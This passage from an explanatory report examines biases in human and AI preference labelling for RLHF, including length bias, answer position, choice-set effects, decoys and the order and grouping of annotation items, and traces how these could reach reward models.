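Their alternative requires retraining the reward model. Like ODIN, it has one output head for quality (Q) and one for length (L), but it keeps the length head and adds a third that reads only the prompt:

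score = Q(x, y) + w(x) × L(x, y)

The weight w(x) determines how much length counts for that prompt. Suppose a short answer has Q = 1.0 and L = 0.2, and a long one has Q = 0.8 and L = 0.9. If w is 0.1, the short answer scores higher, 1.02 to 0.89. If w is 0.8, the long one scores higher, 1.52 to 1.16.

Bu and colleagues trained reward models on WebGPT and measured how often each disagreed with the annotators. The last column follows from their figures, which imply that annotators chose the longer answer in about 59% of the test pairs.

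| Reward model | Accuracy | Errors when the longer answer was chosen | Errors when the shorter answer was chosen | Model picks the longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 19.5% | 64.2% | 74% |
| Balanced by length | 59.1% | 44.3% | 37.2% | 48% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | 45.1% | 39.1% | 48% |
| Adaptive | 63.2% | 30.5% | 46.6% | 60% |

Balancing and ODIN both overcorrected, and their reward models picked the longer answer less often than people did. The adaptive reward model picked it about as often as people did and was slightly more accurate than the ordinary reward model. After PPO, the adaptive model's policy wrote an average of 228 tokens, compared with 261 for the ordinary model's policy and 206 for ODIN's. GPT-4o preferred the adaptive model's policy in 37% of comparisons with the ordinary model's policy, and the ordinary model's policy in 28%.

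These results don't show that the adaptive model learned which questions need long answers. Bu and colleagues call a pair "length-sensitive" when annotators chose the longer answer, and some of those choices may have been mistakes. A correction that reversed those mistakes would be counted as adding errors.

The weight w(x) has the same weakness, because the model learns it from annotators' choices. If annotators favour long answers on subjects they can't check, the model will learn to give length more weight on those subjects. Avoiding this requires some training pairs labelled by people who verified the answers.

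## Which answer is shown first, and which answers are shown together

An answer's position on the annotator's screen and the other answers shown beside it can both change its label. Unlike length, which a correction can measure by counting words, neither can be determined from the answer's text.

### How far people lean towards one side

Studies of human annotators tend to find a preference of a few percentage points for one position, though not always the same one. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, had three to five annotators compare the answers in each pair, then combined their votes. The second answer won 41.6% of about 9,000 pairs and the first won 36.5%, a gap that chance alone would hardly ever produce. The remaining pairs had no clear winner.

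The researchers leave open two plausible explanations for the gap. Annotators may give more weight to the answer they read last, or the second slot may have held more answers from stronger models. The annotators also rated each answer's helpfulness, and they rated the second answer higher in 39.3% of pairs and the first higher in 33.9%. These ratings don't settle which explanation is right, because the annotators could see both answers when they gave them.

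In *Social Arena*, Wang, Wang and colleagues found a similar lean in votes on role-play replies, with 43.6% for option B and 39.2% for option A. They call this a mild position effect, but that holds only if strong and weak models appeared equally often in each slot. Mikhailov and colleagues report the opposite lean in *PRIMEAPE*, where annotators preferred answer A in 58% to 64% of non-tied judgements on every criterion except safety. Each prompt in that dataset has answers from five models. If researchers list them in a fixed order, the first model is always A and the last is always B, so a lean towards A may only mean that the better models came early.

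One way to check for position bias is to have people also rate each answer separately. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 students judge 720 pairs of answers from Anthropic's data. The students preferred the first answer 43% of the time and the second 37%. At a different time, they also rated each answer on its own, and gave the top rating to 23% of the first answers and 16% of the second. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that the first answers were better, though without the separate ratings the students' preference for them would have looked like position bias.

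| Who judged | First answer preferred | Second answer preferred | Second answer's share, without ties | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid annotators, general requests | 36.5% | 41.6% | 53% | Wang, Bukharin and colleagues |
| Paid annotators, role-play replies | 39.2% | 43.6% | 53% | Wang, Wang and colleagues |
| Students, Anthropic's data | 43% | 37% | 46% | Dsouza and Kovatchev |

An even split between first and second answers would not prove that annotators ignored position either. In the data that Wedgwood and colleagues used to study AI judges, people preferred the second answer almost exactly half the time, but the researchers had randomly assigned the answers to first and second place after people voted. Shuffling at that stage hides any position bias in the statistics without removing its effect on the votes.

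These figures suggest that human position bias is small on average, perhaps a few points, but none of them isolates it. Isolating it would require showing the same pairs in both orders.

### AI judges in both orders

Researchers can easily show an AI judge the same pair twice, because it has no memory of the first attempt. Mikhailov and colleagues showed twelve judges each pair in both orders. On average, 64.8% of verdicts stayed the same. In 15.0% of cases the judge picked the answer shown first both times, and in 4.2% it picked the answer shown second both times. In the remaining 16%, it called a tie in one order but not in the other.

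Answer order affected the judges differently. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, picked whichever answer was shown first in both orders 45.7% of the time, while GPT-5 leaned slightly towards the second. Qwen3-32B had almost no lean on average, yet nearly a third of its verdicts changed when the researchers swapped the answers. An average lean near zero therefore doesn't mean that few verdicts depend on the order.

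Wedgwood and colleagues tested three newer judge models on randomly ordered pairs, and all three chose the second answer more often than the first. GPT-5.1 chose it 53.1% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash 52.1%, so their order biases were about as large as those in the human data. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it 61.2% of the time.

### What random order fixes

Suppose again that being shown first adds 0.4 to the log-odds that an answer wins. The table shows how often the better answer in a pair wins.

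| Better answer wins, without position bias | When it comes first | When it comes second | Average over random orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (equally good) | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| 60% | 69% | 50% | 60% |
| 90% | 93% | 86% | 89% |

Showing the answers in random order brings the average back almost exactly to where it would be without the bias. Individual labels still depend on position, mostly when the two answers are close in quality. Showing an answer first instead of second raises its chance of winning by 20 percentage points if the two are equally good, but by only 7 if one is clearly better.

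The human data fit this pattern. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, 3.7 points of the 5.1-point gap came from pairs where annotators thought one answer only "slightly better". The second answer won 56% of those pairs and 52% of the pairs with a stronger preference. But a small difference in quality between the two slots could produce the same pattern. Position may also have had more influence because annotators could not declare a tie. The researchers wanted this rule to make annotators look harder at small differences, but an annotator who found no difference still had to choose an answer.

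The remaining noise does little harm if each pair gets one label, since the label on two equally good answers is random anyway. It does more harm if several people see the pair in the same order. With the bias in the table, the first of two equally good answers wins a majority vote of three annotators 65% of the time. With a hundred annotators, the developer would see a convincing 60% preference for the first answer, caused only by the order. Randomizing the order separately for each annotator prevents this.

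### Why OpenAI's labellers ranked up to nine answers

The number of answers on the screen matters too. Ranking saved OpenAI time because a labeller who has read nine answers can rank them without rereading them for each of the 36 pairs.

Those 36 pairs contain much less information than 36 separate judgements would. If a labeller ranks A above B and B above C, the preference for A over C follows. Nine answers have 362,880 possible orders, so a ranking carries about as much information as 18 or 19 yes-or-no answers. The pairs also share one labeller's habits, so someone who ranks mostly by length produces 36 length-biased labels from a single prompt.

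This repetition explains why the reward model in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* overfitted when OpenAI shuffled the pairs. Each of the nine answers appears in eight pairs, so a single pass through the data used each answer in eight separate updates. This is similar to training on the data eight times, and this reward model tended to overfit after even two passes. It could lower its loss by memorising which particular answers had ranked highly.

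When OpenAI instead kept all the pairs from a prompt in one batch, the reward model scored each of the nine answers once, the loss combined the 36 score differences, and the parameters changed once. This also saved computation, because scoring both answers in every pair separately would have taken 72 scorings.

Batching prevents the repetition from causing overfitting, but it can't undo any effect that reading the nine answers together had on how the labeller judged each one.

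### When a third answer changes the choice between two

The Bradley-Terry model extends naturally to choices from a larger set:

P(y chosen) = e^(r(y)) / the sum of e^(r) over all the answers shown

Under this formula, the odds of choosing answer a over answer b are e^(r(a) − r(b)), regardless of which other answers are shown. This property is called the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA).

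*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong et al., 2024) argues that preferences over text violate IIA because text often has near-equivalents. Its example is guessing someone's favourite pet. If half of people prefer dogs and half prefer cats, "dog" and "cat" each win half the time. Adding "feline" as a third option should leave "dog" at 50% and split the cat lovers between the other two. The formula instead predicts a third for each option, which would mean that some dog lovers changed their minds because a synonym for "cat" was added.

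Which answers are shown together can reverse what a reward model learns about length. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer detailed answers, 40% prefer short ones, and none has a preference among the detailed answers.

| Answers on the screen | Short answer chosen | Each detailed answer chosen | Learned score, detailed minus short |
|---|---|---|---|
| One short, one detailed | 40% | 60% | 0.41 |
| One short, two detailed | 40% | 30% | −0.29 |
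| One short, three detailed | 40% | 20% | −0.69 |

The same annotators vote in every row. When they are shown two or more detailed answers, the votes for detail are split among them, and the reward model learns to prefer the short answer even though most annotators like it less.

Xu and colleagues produced this reversal with a real reward model. They used one prompt, about whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize, with short answers from GPT-3.5 and more informative ones from GPT-4. GPT-4 also simulated the annotators and chose an informative answer about 70% of the time. They trained one reward model on 800 choices between one answer of each kind, and another on 800 choices between one short answer and three informative ones. The first model picked the preferred answer in about 70% of test pairs. The second did worse than guessing and tended to score the short answers higher.

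Simulated choices on a single prompt are weak evidence about people, but the arithmetic applies to anyone who is indifferent between near-copies. Xu and colleagues also prove more generally that a reward model learns to favour detailed answers only if people choose them more often than the average share of detailed answers in sets that contain both kinds. If the starting model writes detailed answers 80% of the time, just over half the annotators must choose them when answers are shown in pairs. The formula puts the threshold at 66% for sets of four and 77% for sets of nine. In sets larger than two, the threshold rises as the model writes more of the kind of answer people prefer.

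This problem arises when people pick a favourite from a longer list, not when they compare ordinary preference pairs. For example, a model might suggest several replies and a customer-service worker might send one. Xu and colleagues suggest that breaking such choices into pairs might help. That works for full rankings like OpenAI's, because someone who prefers detail ranks both detailed answers above the short one, so each detailed answer still beats the short one 60% of the time. It does not work if annotators mark only a favourite. In the second row of the table, the short answer would then beat a given detailed answer 40 times for every 30 times it lost.

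Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) can also distort length when people compare only two answers, if the training method uses an answer's own probability as its score. Suppose 60% of people prefer an idea that takes ten words to express and 40% prefer one that takes a thousand. The long idea can be worded in far more ways, so suppose it has a hundred versions and the short idea has ten. If the policy reflects the 60/40 split by making each short version 1.5 times as likely as each long version, it expresses the short idea only 13% of the time. Xu and colleagues show that two published methods, inclusive learning and sequence likelihood calibration, have this flaw. DPO avoids it when people compare two answers because it measures each answer's probability relative to the starting model.

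### Decoys

Near-copies take votes from each other, but adding a similar option that is clearly worse can increase votes for the better one. Psychologists call this the decoy effect. A shopper who can't decide between a $300 phone and a $600 phone may choose the $600 one after seeing a mid-range model for $599, because the $600 phone now looks like a bargain. Likewise, an annotator might find a subtly wrong answer more believable when it appears next to an absurd one.

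Liu and He (2024), in *The Decoy Dilemma in Online Medical Information Evaluation*, tested whether seeing an obviously false article changes how credible people find a more plausible piece of misinformation on much the same subject. They analysed 540 people who read search results about COVID-19 treatments and rated the articles' credibility. Everyone's results included the plausible article, but only half of the participants also saw the obviously false one, which served as a decoy.

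Across all participants, the decoy made no significant difference in any of the three treatments. For example, the average rating for one article was 3.95 without the decoy and 3.98 with it. Among people who opened the decoy first, the rating of that article rose to 4.44, but there was no such effect in the other two treatments. People without prior knowledge of hydroxychloroquine rated the misleading article significantly lower when the decoy was present, which is the reverse of a decoy effect. With this many subgroups, a few significant results in either direction are not very convincing.

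GPT-4o was more consistent and rated the misleading article higher on all three treatments when the decoy was present. Liu and He conclude that AI judges are more susceptible to decoys than people are. But their results for some other models are hard to rely on because the same averages appear under different models' names.

Participants in this experiment rated web pages rather than choosing between answers. The experiment gives little reason to think decoys seriously distort human preference data, but it doesn't rule out an effect when an annotator has to read every answer in a set.

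### Judging answers together or separately

Even without a third option, people may judge two things differently side by side than one at a time. The psychologist Christopher Hsee demonstrated this in 1996 with two second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, while the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw both offered more for the larger dictionary, but among people who saw only one, those who saw the smaller dictionary offered more. The number of entries is hard to judge without a comparison, while a torn cover is obviously a defect.

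An omission in an answer, like the number of entries in a dictionary, can be hard to judge without a comparison. A reader may not notice that an answer about parking fines leaves out the appeal deadline until another answer mentions it. Comparing answers side by side should therefore help people value completeness. It also makes differences in length obvious, so it might strengthen length bias, but that is a guess based on the dictionary example, not a finding about language models.

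Dsouza and Kovatchev's study provides some evidence on how often the two formats disagree, because each student judged the same answers in both. The researchers compared the answer favoured by each student's separate ratings with that student's direct choice. The two matched exactly in 60% of cases. In another 28%, one format gave a tie and the other did not. In the remaining 12%, the student chose one answer but rated the other higher.

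For comparison, two different students who judged the same pair side by side agreed 59% of the time. Changing the format therefore changed the verdict about as often as switching to a different student did. The format may not have caused all the changes, because students might also have contradicted themselves when repeating a comparison in the same format.

Side-by-side comparison seems to bring out finer distinctions. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, annotators consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of the pairs where both answers had the same helpfulness rating on a five-point scale. But Dsouza and Kovatchev found no evidence that choices were more reliable than ratings. Chance-corrected agreement between student annotators was 0.43 for choices and 0.48 for ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement.

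Researchers who prefer separate ratings still have to decide which rater scores which outputs. Parker Riley and colleagues studied this choice in 2024 for machine translation, where professional raters mark the errors in each system's output. They found that system rankings were more stable from one evaluation to the next when the same rater scored all the translations of a passage.

A comparison of two translation systems is more precise when the same rater scores both systems' translations of a passage, because some raters are stricter than others. Suppose raters' strictness has a standard deviation of one point, and each score also contains a random error with a standard deviation of one point. If different raters score the two translations, the difference between the scores has a variance of 4. If one rater scores both, the strictness cancels out and the variance falls to 2, so the evaluation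 needs half as many passages for the same precision.

Preference pairs have the advantage that the same person judges both answers. But a rater who scores several versions of a passage in a row can compare each one with those before it, even if the screen shows only one at a time. If these comparisons shift every rater's scores in the same direction, the ranking could be very stable and still be wrong.

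## Whether the order and grouping of questions changes judgements

People who judge preference pairs may also compare each pair with the ones they have just seen. In other annotation tasks, earlier items seem to change later labels, usually by a few percentage points and occasionally by much more. Nobody appears to have tested this directly with preference pairs, so most of the evidence comes from people who labelled tweets, rated translations or judged the size of circles.

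### Four ways that earlier items can matter

Contrast pushes a judgement away from what the annotator has just seen, and assimilation pulls it closer. *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2024) illustrates contrast with a very tall person who makes other people seem shorter, and assimilation with an unethical politician who makes other politicians seem less ethical. Fatigue makes annotators less careful as a session goes on, while learning makes them more accurate as they come to understand the task.

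| Mechanism | What it depends on | Expected pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast | Content of recent items | A mediocre answer scores higher after bad answers than after good ones |
| Assimilation | Content of recent items | A mediocre answer scores lower after bad answers than after good ones |
| Fatigue | Number of items so far | Accuracy falls, and annotators rely more on easy or habitual choices |
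| Learning | Number of items so far | Accuracy rises, probably fastest at the start |

*Improving Annotation Quality* (Beck, 2025) distinguishes order effects that depend on content from those that depend on time, and shuffling affects the two differently. If each annotator gets a different random order, contrast and assimilation mostly average out, because each item follows good items for some annotators and bad ones for others. Fatigue and learning still occur, but they no longer affect the same items every time.

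Much of the evidence on question order comes from survey research. Beck and colleagues cite the standard work, Schuman and Presser's *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys*, as evidence that order matters. Swapping two questions about abortion changed the opinions people reported, and reordering the questions on an anxiety scale raised anxiety scores. An earlier question can change how people understand a later one. Most studies also find that answers get worse as a survey gets longer, because people settle for a good-enough answer instead of weighing every option.

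Questions about opinions are more sensitive to order than questions about facts, according to survey research that Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) cite in *Annotation Sensitivity*. Preference annotation involves both factual questions, such as whether an answer names the right president, and questions of opinion, such as whether it is too blunt. Order effects may therefore be larger for tone and style than for correctness.

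### Evidence of contrast and assimilation

Eckman, Beck and colleagues asked 1,007 people to label 20 tweets as hate speech, offensive language or neither (*Improving Label Collection Through Social Science Insights*, 2022). Annotators called the same middling tweets hate speech 51% of the time after less hateful tweets, but 33% of the time after more hateful ones. Beck calls this initial evidence for a contrast effect.

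In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset*, Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts (2025) asked annotators to score texts from objective to subjective. One annotator said in an interview that after several subjective texts in a row, they might have started looking for signs of objectivity and scored the next text as more objective. This is one person's impression, but it suggests how a contrast effect might arise.

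Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, looked for such effects in existing datasets. They fitted this formula to each annotator's labels:

current label = β₀ + β₁ × previous label + β₂ × expert label + noise

The expert label accounts for the label the item deserved. If annotators judge each item on its own, β₁ is zero. A negative β₁ suggests contrast, and a positive one suggests assimilation. Tasks with two possible labels used the logistic version of the formula.

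In two such tasks, β₁ was negative among workers who agreed with the experts at least 60% of the time. It was −0.17 for judging whether one sentence followed from another and −0.57 for judging which of two events happened first. The second value means that the odds of a label were about 43% lower right after the same label than right after the other one.

The gambler's fallacy is another possible explanation, besides contrast. People who expect two labels to be equally common may also expect them to alternate, so after several "yes" answers a "no" seems due. Other researchers have found this fallacy in the decisions of loan officers, asylum judges and baseball umpires. An annotator of preference pairs who has chosen the left answer four times in a row might likewise start to favour the right, which would only add noise to the data if the answers were placed at random.

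The opposite happened when workers scored translations on a 100-point slider, where a high score made the next one slightly higher. For reliable workers, β₁ was 0.030 overall. It fell from 0.044 in the first third of a 100-item task to 0.015 in the last third, which suggests the workers relied less on the previous item as they settled on a scale. Among workers whose scores failed the quality checks, β₁ was 0.192 and did not decline.

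Mathur and colleagues found a larger effect of the previous item when they compared extremes. A translation that followed a high-quality one scored 0.18 standard deviations higher than one that followed a low-quality one. Averaging the scores of 15 workers still left a gap of 0.12, because all of them had seen the translations in the same order. The researchers recommend giving each worker a separate random order, so that the bias varies between workers and averaging can reduce it.

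Previous scores showed no reliable effect on later ones in a task where workers rated news headlines for six emotions and for how positive or negative the headlines were. Six other ratings separated any two ratings of the same emotion, which may have weakened the previous score's influence. The dataset was also fairly small.

### Five circles in every possible order

Tweets and translations differ in many ways, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of order. In *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation*, Wang and Pananjady (2022) used a much simpler task, showing 240 workers five circles one at a time and asking how large each was compared with the whole set. Workers answered on a ten-band scale, from the smallest 10% to the largest 10%, and could not go back. Two workers saw each of the 120 possible orders. Every circle appeared equally often in every position, so differences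 in ratings between positions could not come from differences between circles.

The average scores of the five circles were closer together at the start of the sequence than at the end. The two smallest circles scored lower the later they appeared, while the largest scored slightly higher. An average over all five would partly hide the effect because these changes go in opposite directions. Workers seem to have scored cautiously at first because a more extreme circle might still come.

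In another experiment, 25 workers saw five small circles followed by five large ones, and 25 others saw the same five large circles twice. The first group rated the last five circles 8.99 out of 10 on average, while the second group rated the same circles 6.78.

Most of this apparently large contrast effect comes from the instructions, which required workers to rate each circle against the full set of ten. Someone who knew the full set would have given the last five circles an average of 8 in the first group and 5.5 in the second, a difference of 2.5 points compared with the 2.2 observed. Workers who had just seen small circles rated the large ones about a point too high, which is a clearer sign of contrast. If annotators have to decide whether an answer is "above average", their judgements are likewise liable to depend on the answers they have already seen.

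A third experiment showed that people can remember which of two items is larger and still score them in the wrong order. Fifty workers saw the smallest circle first, then the three largest in increasing order, and finally the second-smallest. Afterwards, 25 correctly recalled that the last circle was larger than the first, but 16 of those 25 had given scores that did not reflect this. When Wang and Pananjady swapped the first and last circles, 49 of 50 other workers scored them in the right order.

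### Correcting scores for order

Wang and Pananjady also propose a correction. They assume that an evaluator scores each item by its rank among the items seen so far:

score of item t = r / (t + 1) + noise

Here t is the item's position in the sequence and r is its rank among the first t items, counting from the lowest. The first item has nothing to compare with, so its score is ½ whatever its quality. If all orders are equally likely, the score is also the estimate of an item's final rank with the smallest average squared error.

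The table applies the formula, without noise, to the order from the third experiment.

| Position | True rank out of five | Rank so far | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 of 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 of 2 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 of 3 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 of 4 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 of 5 | 0.33 |

The last circle has the lowest score although it is larger than the first. The correction rebuilds the ranking one item at a time:

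1. Multiply the item's score by t + 1 and take the nearest whole number from 1 to t. This estimates its rank among the items so far.
2. Insert the item at that rank in a running list.
3. Repeat with the next item.

For the last circle, 0.33 × 6 is about 2, so it goes into second place, which restores the true order.

The method did less well on the real scores from all 120 orders. It overcorrected, and ranking the circles by their raw scores worked better. The workers had some idea of the scale before they began, because the instructions included example shapes and a circle could not be larger than the screen.

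A modified version represents this prior knowledge as n₀ imaginary earlier items and replaces t + 1 with n₀ + t + 1. It beat the raw scores in the second experiment with n₀ set to 5 or 10, and in the third with several values of n₀. But the right n₀ depends on the evaluator's experience. Wang and Pananjady suggest using the method to flag cases for a closer look, not to replace the raw scores.

The correction needs a score for each item, so it does not apply directly to preference pairs, where an annotator may only say which answer is better. It could help with datasets whose annotators rate answers one at a time.

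### Fewer hateful labels later in a batch

Beck and colleagues tested whether labels change over a longer session. They analysed labels from 908 members of Prolific, an online panel, who each judged a batch of 50 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. The researchers had assigned the 3,000 tweets to batches and positions at random, so the share of hateful tweets should have been about the same at every position.

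The share of tweets labelled as hateful or offensive fell as the batch went on. The fitted line drops by 0.057 percentage points per position for hate speech and 0.090 for offensive language. By this estimate, the fiftieth tweet was 2.8 percentage points less likely than the first to be labelled hateful and 4.5 percentage points less likely to be labelled offensive.

The weakness of this evidence is that each tweet kept the same position for everyone who labelled it. The 3,000 tweets were split into 60 batches of 50, so the 60 tweets shown first were different from the 60 shown last. If the tweets in later positions happened to be milder, the result would look like an order effect. Adding to the 44,550 labels without changing the order would not solve this, because all the labels for a given tweet would still come from the same position.

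The standard errors that Beck and colleagues report match those for 44,550 independent labels. But about 15 people labelled each tweet, and if two labels on the same tweet had a correlation of 0.3, those 15 labels would carry only as much information as 15 / (1 + 14 × 0.3), or about three, independent ones. The standard errors would then be 2.3 times as large. The decline in hate speech labels would be 1.7 standard errors from zero instead of 3.8, and could well be chance. The decline in offensive language labels would be 2.5 standard errors from zero instead of 5.6, which is more convincing but far from certain.

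The cause is also unclear. Beck and colleagues tentatively suggest fatigue or boredom, partly because the decline did not vary across screen layouts in the way context effects would predict. But the rate of hateful labels could also fall through contrast, if annotators remember more and more offensive tweets and the next one seems mild, or through learning, if they begin to apply the definition of hate speech more strictly. Separating these explanations would require some tweets with known answers, to show whether accuracy rose or fell.

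Studies that look for carelessness more directly are small. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three annotators and counted how many times in a row each gave the same label. The average run grew from about 1.4–1.5 labels in the training batch to 1.7–1.9 by the sixth and seventh batches, although the trend was weak for one annotator. Agreement between annotators fell most in the batches where long runs became more common.

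Longer runs of the same label may mean that annotators were paying less attention, but they can also occur when one label becomes more common. With three equally common labels in random order, the average run is 1.5 items. If one label accounts for 60% of the items and the others for 20% each, the average rises to about 1.8, even if annotators are just as attentive.

An annotator's accuracy can change a great deal within one session. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) examines people who sorted images into ten categories. One was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then deteriorated sharply. Another improved at first, stayed nearly perfect for most of the session, then declined and partly recovered. The researchers chose these cases because they showed clear changes, so we can't infer from them how common such changes are. Still, they show that learning and fatigue can affect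 the same person in one session, and a straight line fitted to everyone's labels could miss both.

### Grouping related questions

Kern and colleagues provide the closest test of grouping. They randomly assigned annotators to one of five layouts for the two questions about each tweet, and every layout covered the same 3,000 tweets. Beck and colleagues later analysed the resulting labels for order effects.

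| Layout | Labelled hate speech | Labelled offensive |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| Successive screens, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| Successive screens, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| Hate speech for all tweets, then offensive language | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| Offensive language for all tweets, then hate speech | 31.8% | 59.0% |

Annotators applied each label least often when both questions were on one screen. Moving the questions to successive screens raised the rate for offensive language by about seven percentage points. Kern and colleagues offer two explanations. On the single screen, where the hate speech button came first, some annotators may have stopped after ticking one label, although they could tick both. Seeing both labels together may also have made people think harder about the difference between them. The experiment cannot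 separate these explanations, and the researchers say they should have included a version with the buttons reversed.

Grouping questions by topic instead of by tweet also changed judgements. Averaged across the two orders, annotators called about 33% of tweets hateful when they answered the hate speech question for all their tweets in one block, and about 29% when they answered both questions about one tweet before moving to the next. The share of tweets labelled offensive changed less and in the other direction, at about 57% when annotators answered in blocks and 59% when they answered tweet by tweet.

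The effect of asking a question second was less consistent. The offensive language rate was 4.6 points lower when that question came in the second block than in the first. Kern and colleagues suspect that people were tired or bored by then, since they were seeing the same 50 tweets again. But when the questions were on successive screens, their order made almost no difference to the offensive language rate and changed the hate speech rate by only 1.4 points. That 1.4-point difference is about two standard errors even if every label is independent, so it is much weaker evidence than the differences between layouts.

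The 2022 experiment with 1,007 annotators, published as *Improving Labeling Through Social Science Insights*, found a larger difference. According to Kern and colleagues, annotators labelled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when the hate speech question came first and 39.3% when it came second. The figure was 41.3% when annotators used a single screen.

However, order was not the only thing that changed. As Eckman and colleagues' account of the design shows, the second question depended on the answer to the first:

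- When hate speech came first, annotators saw the offensive language question only if they answered "no".
- When offensive language came first, they saw the hate speech question only if they answered "yes".

An annotator who wanted to finish quickly could therefore say "yes" to hate speech when that question came first, or "no" to offensive language when that one did. The first shortcut raises the hate speech rate, and the second lowers it, because annotators in that version could call a tweet hateful only after calling it offensive. Survey researchers have found that people give wrong answers to shorten a questionnaire. The rates fit this explanation, since annotators put 27% of tweets in neither category when offensive language came first, compared with 18% when hate speech did. In the later experiment, where everyone answered both questions, order had a much smaller effect on hate speech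 labels, so skipped questions may explain much of the 7.3-point gap.

Researchers face a similar choice when they collect several preference judgements of each pair. Wu and Aji, for example, asked separately about accuracy, helpfulness and language. An annotator could answer all three questions about one pair before moving on, or judge every pair for accuracy first. The tweet experiments suggest that this choice could shift the results by several points, but they don't show which layout gives better labels. Kern and colleagues had no independent measure of which tweets were hateful, and they concluded that none of their five layouts was clearly best.

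### What preference data show

The same annotator can give very different scores to nearly identical chatbot exchanges. Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 pairs of such exchanges in PRISM, which uses a 100-point scale, and the annotator's two scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of them (19.9%). One annotator rated an exchange in which the user says "Hello" and the model offers to help on three occasions, and scored it 10, 50 and 100.

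This shows that the scores are unstable, but not that order caused the instability. The greeting may have scored 10 because it followed something much better, but the annotator may also have been careless, changed their mind about what the scale meant, or had no real opinion about a greeting. To find an order effect, researchers would have to randomly assign annotators to score the same exchange early or late in a session, or after good or bad answers, and then compare the scores. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend checking whether preferences change with presentation order, but their main experiments test repeated items and changes in wording.

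Choices between two answers are unstable too. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. We would expect this rate if people had an 80% chance of picking their usual favourite each time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). As with PRISM, a change of mind after three days is not evidence of an order effect.

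*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) concludes that human feedback partly reflects the interface that collects it, which makes an effect of order or grouping plausible. But no published experiment appears to have shown annotators the same preference pairs in different orders, or compared grouping related prompts together with scattering them through a session.

The results from tweets and circles may not carry over directly to preference pairs, because comparing two answers gives some protection against contrast. If a run of bad answers makes the next two answers each seem one point better, a score for either alone would rise by a point, but the difference between them would stay the same, so the annotator's choice should not change. Contrast could still affect the choice by changing what the annotator pays attention to. For example, someone who has just caught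 a serious error in a long answer might be more suspicious of the next long answer.

Comparing two answers offers less protection against fatigue, and fatigue could worsen length bias even if the annotator likes long answers no more than before. For example, length might add 0.2 to the log-odds of choosing an answer throughout the session, while the effect of correctness falls from 0.9 to 0.4 because the annotator checks fewer facts.

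| Pairs | Longer answer chosen, early in session | Longer answer chosen, late in session |
|---|---|---|
| Longer answer is more correct | 75% | 65% |
| Longer answer is less correct | 33% | 45% |
| Equal mix of both | 54% | 55% |

The tired annotator chooses a long, less correct answer much more often, yet the overall share of longer answers chosen hardly changes. Grouping related prompts could make these errors more or less common. An annotator who has just looked up the deadline for contesting a parking fine can check the next answer about parking fines more easily, but might pay less attention by the tenth.

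## How order effects reach the model, and how to design a study that measures them

An order effect in the labels could change a trained model in two ways. If it biases most annotators in the same direction, the model can learn that bias as if it were a real preference. If it biases them in different directions, the labels become noisier, and the model may rely on features that are easy to learn, such as length. Nobody appears to have traced an order effect from preference pairs to a reward model, so the evidence for both comes from related experiments.

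### Classifiers trained on five layouts

Kern and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model, to recognise hate speech and offensive language. They trained ten models on the labels from each of their five layouts. Every training set contained the same 2,250 tweets with three labels each. They tested the models on 750 other tweets, with labels from all five layouts. The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on tweets that have the label and on tweets that don't.

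| Layout that produced the training labels | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 77.2% | 69.0% |
| Successive screens, hate speech first | 79.2% | 70.4% |
| Successive screens, offensive language first | 80.2% | 68.1% |
| Hate speech for all tweets, then offensive language | 79.7% | 70.1% |
| Offensive language for all tweets, then hate speech | 79.4% | 69.6% |

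For offensive language, models trained on labels from the one-screen layout had the lowest accuracy, and their predictions differed most from the rest. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, they agreed with the other layouts' models at 0.68 to 0.75, while the other four layouts' models agreed with one another at 0.86 to 0.90. Those four layouts also had different annotators from one another, so a change of annotators alone is unlikely to explain the gap. This is fairly good evidence that grouping two questions on one screen affected the trained model. The evidence for an effect of question order is much weaker, because reversing the two questions made little difference to the predictions about offensive language.

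The models did not do best on test labels from the layout they were trained on, as they should have if they had learned habits specific to that layout. Some of the differences look more like noise. Models predicting offensive language did worse on test labels from annotators' second pass through the tweets than on labels from the first pass. Hate speech models trained on second-pass labels also needed more data to reach acceptable accuracy, although the researchers trained only one model at each data size. Fatigue could explain both results, but Kern and colleagues did not test for it.

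### When the shift has a direction

A shift that affects most annotators alike does not average out. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) works through the arithmetic for stress, and the same reasoning applies to fatigue. Suppose a fifth of the labels come from stressed or tired annotators, and their state makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose a certain kind of answer. Across the whole dataset, that answer's chance of winning rises by 3 points, say from 50% to 53%. Collecting more labels under the same conditions would only make the estimate of 53% more precise.

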